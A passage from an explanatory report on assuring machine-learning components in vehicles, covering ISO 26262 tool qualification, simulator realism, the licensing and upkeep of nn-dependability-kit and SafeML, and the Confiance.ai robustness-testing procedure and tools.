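- Acceptability: anything in the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Acceptability is especially hard to establish for a network, because engineers cannot easily tell which parameters the network needs. Tambon and colleagues note that the approach lacks a clear checklist and did not seem to be widely used in 2021.

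The first usable guidance on machine learning from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, covers "Level 1" systems, which assist a person. An aircraft maker that wants a network to act alone would therefore need to look beyond it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the guidance as a roadmap towards a framework for trustworthy AI.

### Qualifying the tools

If a bug made nn-dependability-kit underestimate every fall in the score, the fog result would look better than it should. Tool qualification is the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for the way engineers use its output.

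Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, explains the rules in part 8 of ISO 26262. Engineers first decide whether an error in the tool could affect the safety of the product. If it could not, the tool impact is TI1, and if it could, it is TI2. They then judge how likely they are to prevent or notice such an error, from TD1 (very likely) to TD3 (unlikely). Together these give the tool confidence level (TCL):

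| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but one at TCL2 or TCL3 does. The qualification effort also depends on the safety level of the product. For a TCL3 tool in a product at the strictest level, ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or choosing one developed according to a safety standard.

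The impact level depends on how engineers use the tool. Guo's example is a simulator, which has a low impact if engineers use it only for quick checks before testing on the real hardware, but a high impact if its results replace some of those tests. By the same reasoning, perturbation loss would probably be TI1 when developers use it only to decide which images to collect, and TI2 when they use its result as evidence in the safety case.

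A team can sometimes avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output another way. Two engineers could calculate the perturbation loss with separately written programs, which might justify TD1. A small independent program that checks a formal verifier's proof certificates could serve the same purpose.

Guo suggests testing with many more images as another way to reach TD1. With 500 training images and 500 test images, a fault in the training software could go unnoticed, but a much larger number would probably reveal it. This makes sense for software that trains a network but not for software that measures one, because a program that miscounts errors can do so however many images it is given. Even for training software, the extra images can reveal only faults that appear in the conditions they cover.

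Simulators need a check on realism as well as on their code. TR 5469 recommends assessing four properties, which for a fog simulator would lead to these questions:

- Fitness for purpose: does it cover the kinds of fog in which the car will drive?
- Capability: can it reveal the mistakes that matter?
- Correctness: does the code do what its designers intended?
- Accuracy: do classifiers make the same mistakes in simulated fog as in real fog?

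Aviation has a comparable scheme for tools, DO-330. It generally requires more evidence for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software than for one that could only fail to detect an error.

A monitor such as SafeML or the kit's activation monitor runs in the car, so it is part of the product and not just a development tool. Engineers have to develop it to the standard that its role requires. A version in a research notebook could help them test the idea, but they would probably have to rewrite it for the car.

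### Research code, licences and upkeep

Cheng and colleagues describe nn-dependability-kit as a research tool and strongly advise industrial users to buy IBM's CPLEX solver instead of using the supplied one, which may crash. If it does, the kit switches to a second solver, which may crash on the same problem. A crash wastes time but is fairly harmless because, unlike a wrong result that looks normal, it gives an engineer nothing to mistake for a proof.

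Guo is right that open-source tools are difficult to qualify. An assessor will usually want a description of what each function should do, tests that confirm it, and a list of known faults, all for the exact version that the team used. Researchers rarely have a reason to write these documents. But Guo's claim that open-source tools have no quality control is too sweeping, since Torch-Uncertainty, for example, has automated tests that cover about 98% of its code. Guo also works for Renesas, which supplies its own tools and offers to help customers qualify them.

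Open code has the advantage that the carmaker can inspect and validate it without the original developers. Some metrics are easy to check by hand. For example, the pair coverage for the six motorway photographs in the kit's example should be 32/57. A team could add other small cases with known answers.

Licences also affect how a company can use the code. nn-dependability-kit is released under version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone who distributes a program based on such code generally has to offer the program's source code under the same licence, and a similar duty applies to modified versions that people use over a network. A carmaker could run the kit internally without much difficulty, but if it built the kit's monitor into a car, it might have to publish code it wants to keep secret. Aslansefat and colleagues released SafeML under the MIT licence, which lets companies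 use the code in closed products if they keep the copyright notice.

The kit also depends on other software, including PyTorch and several solvers, and a new version of any of these could change its results or stop it from working. Because a car stays on the road for many years, the carmaker should archive the exact versions of the tools, the network and the data so that it can reproduce the evidence if someone later discovers a defect.

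### Confiance.ai and other industrial uses

Confiance.ai is a French research programme in which companies and institutes develop methods for trustworthy machine learning. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe its procedure for testing how well a network copes with disturbed inputs. It begins with a requirement that states the largest acceptable change in the network's behaviour for a given strength of disturbance. The engineer then:

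1. chooses a tool that suits the data, the task and the type of disturbance
2. applies the disturbance to the test data and measures the network's performance
3. compares the result with the performance on the original data
4. reports that the network meets the requirement if the difference is within the limit
5. reduces the disturbance and tries again if the difference is slightly too large, or ends the study if it is much too large

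The requirement provides the limit that was missing from the fog example. An engineer who reduces the disturbance until the classifier passes has not shown that it meets the requirement. Suppose accuracy may fall by at most 2 percentage points at blur strength 3, and it falls by 2.4 points at strength 3 and 1.7 points at strength 2. The classifier tolerates blur of strength 2 but fails the requirement, so the carmaker would have to improve the classifier or show that blur of strength 3 will not occur.

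The programme supplies seven tools for this work, including:

| Tool | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Attack Characterization | Deliberate attacks of different strengths |
| AIMOS | Whether outputs change as they should when inputs change |
| Amplification Method | Increasing noise in images and time series |
| Non-overlapping Corruption Benchmarker | Loss of accuracy under artificial versions of natural damage |
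| Chiru | Noise and blur, with a graphical display of the results |

AIMOS performs metamorphic testing, which checks whether a classifier's outputs for an image and an altered copy are related as expected, instead of comparing one output with a label. For example, a stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign when the image is slightly blurred, and a "turn left" sign should be classified as "turn right" when the image is mirrored. Engineers can therefore use unlabelled images, but a classifier that gives the same wrong answer for both images will pass the blur test.

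Many of the disturbances in AIMOS correspond to a physical cause. For example, motion blur represents a vibrating camera, and missing lines of pixels represent a damaged sensor. The engineer can therefore link each of these tests to an entry in the hazard analysis, which makes the results easier to use in a safety case.

Companies have tried the procedure and its tools on welding inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in industry. Awadid and Robert report that the feedback led to improvements in AIMOS. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses the tools found or whether the tested networks became more reliable.

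The other industrial evidence has similar limits. Audi used a proprietary version of nn-dependability-kit on a motorway driving component for level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over. Cheng and colleagues published neither the results nor the safety case. The retinopathy and tunnel trials are better documented, but they were evaluations by the kit's developers and users. Neither Awadid and Robert nor Cheng and colleagues report that a certification body approved a product based on their tools' results.
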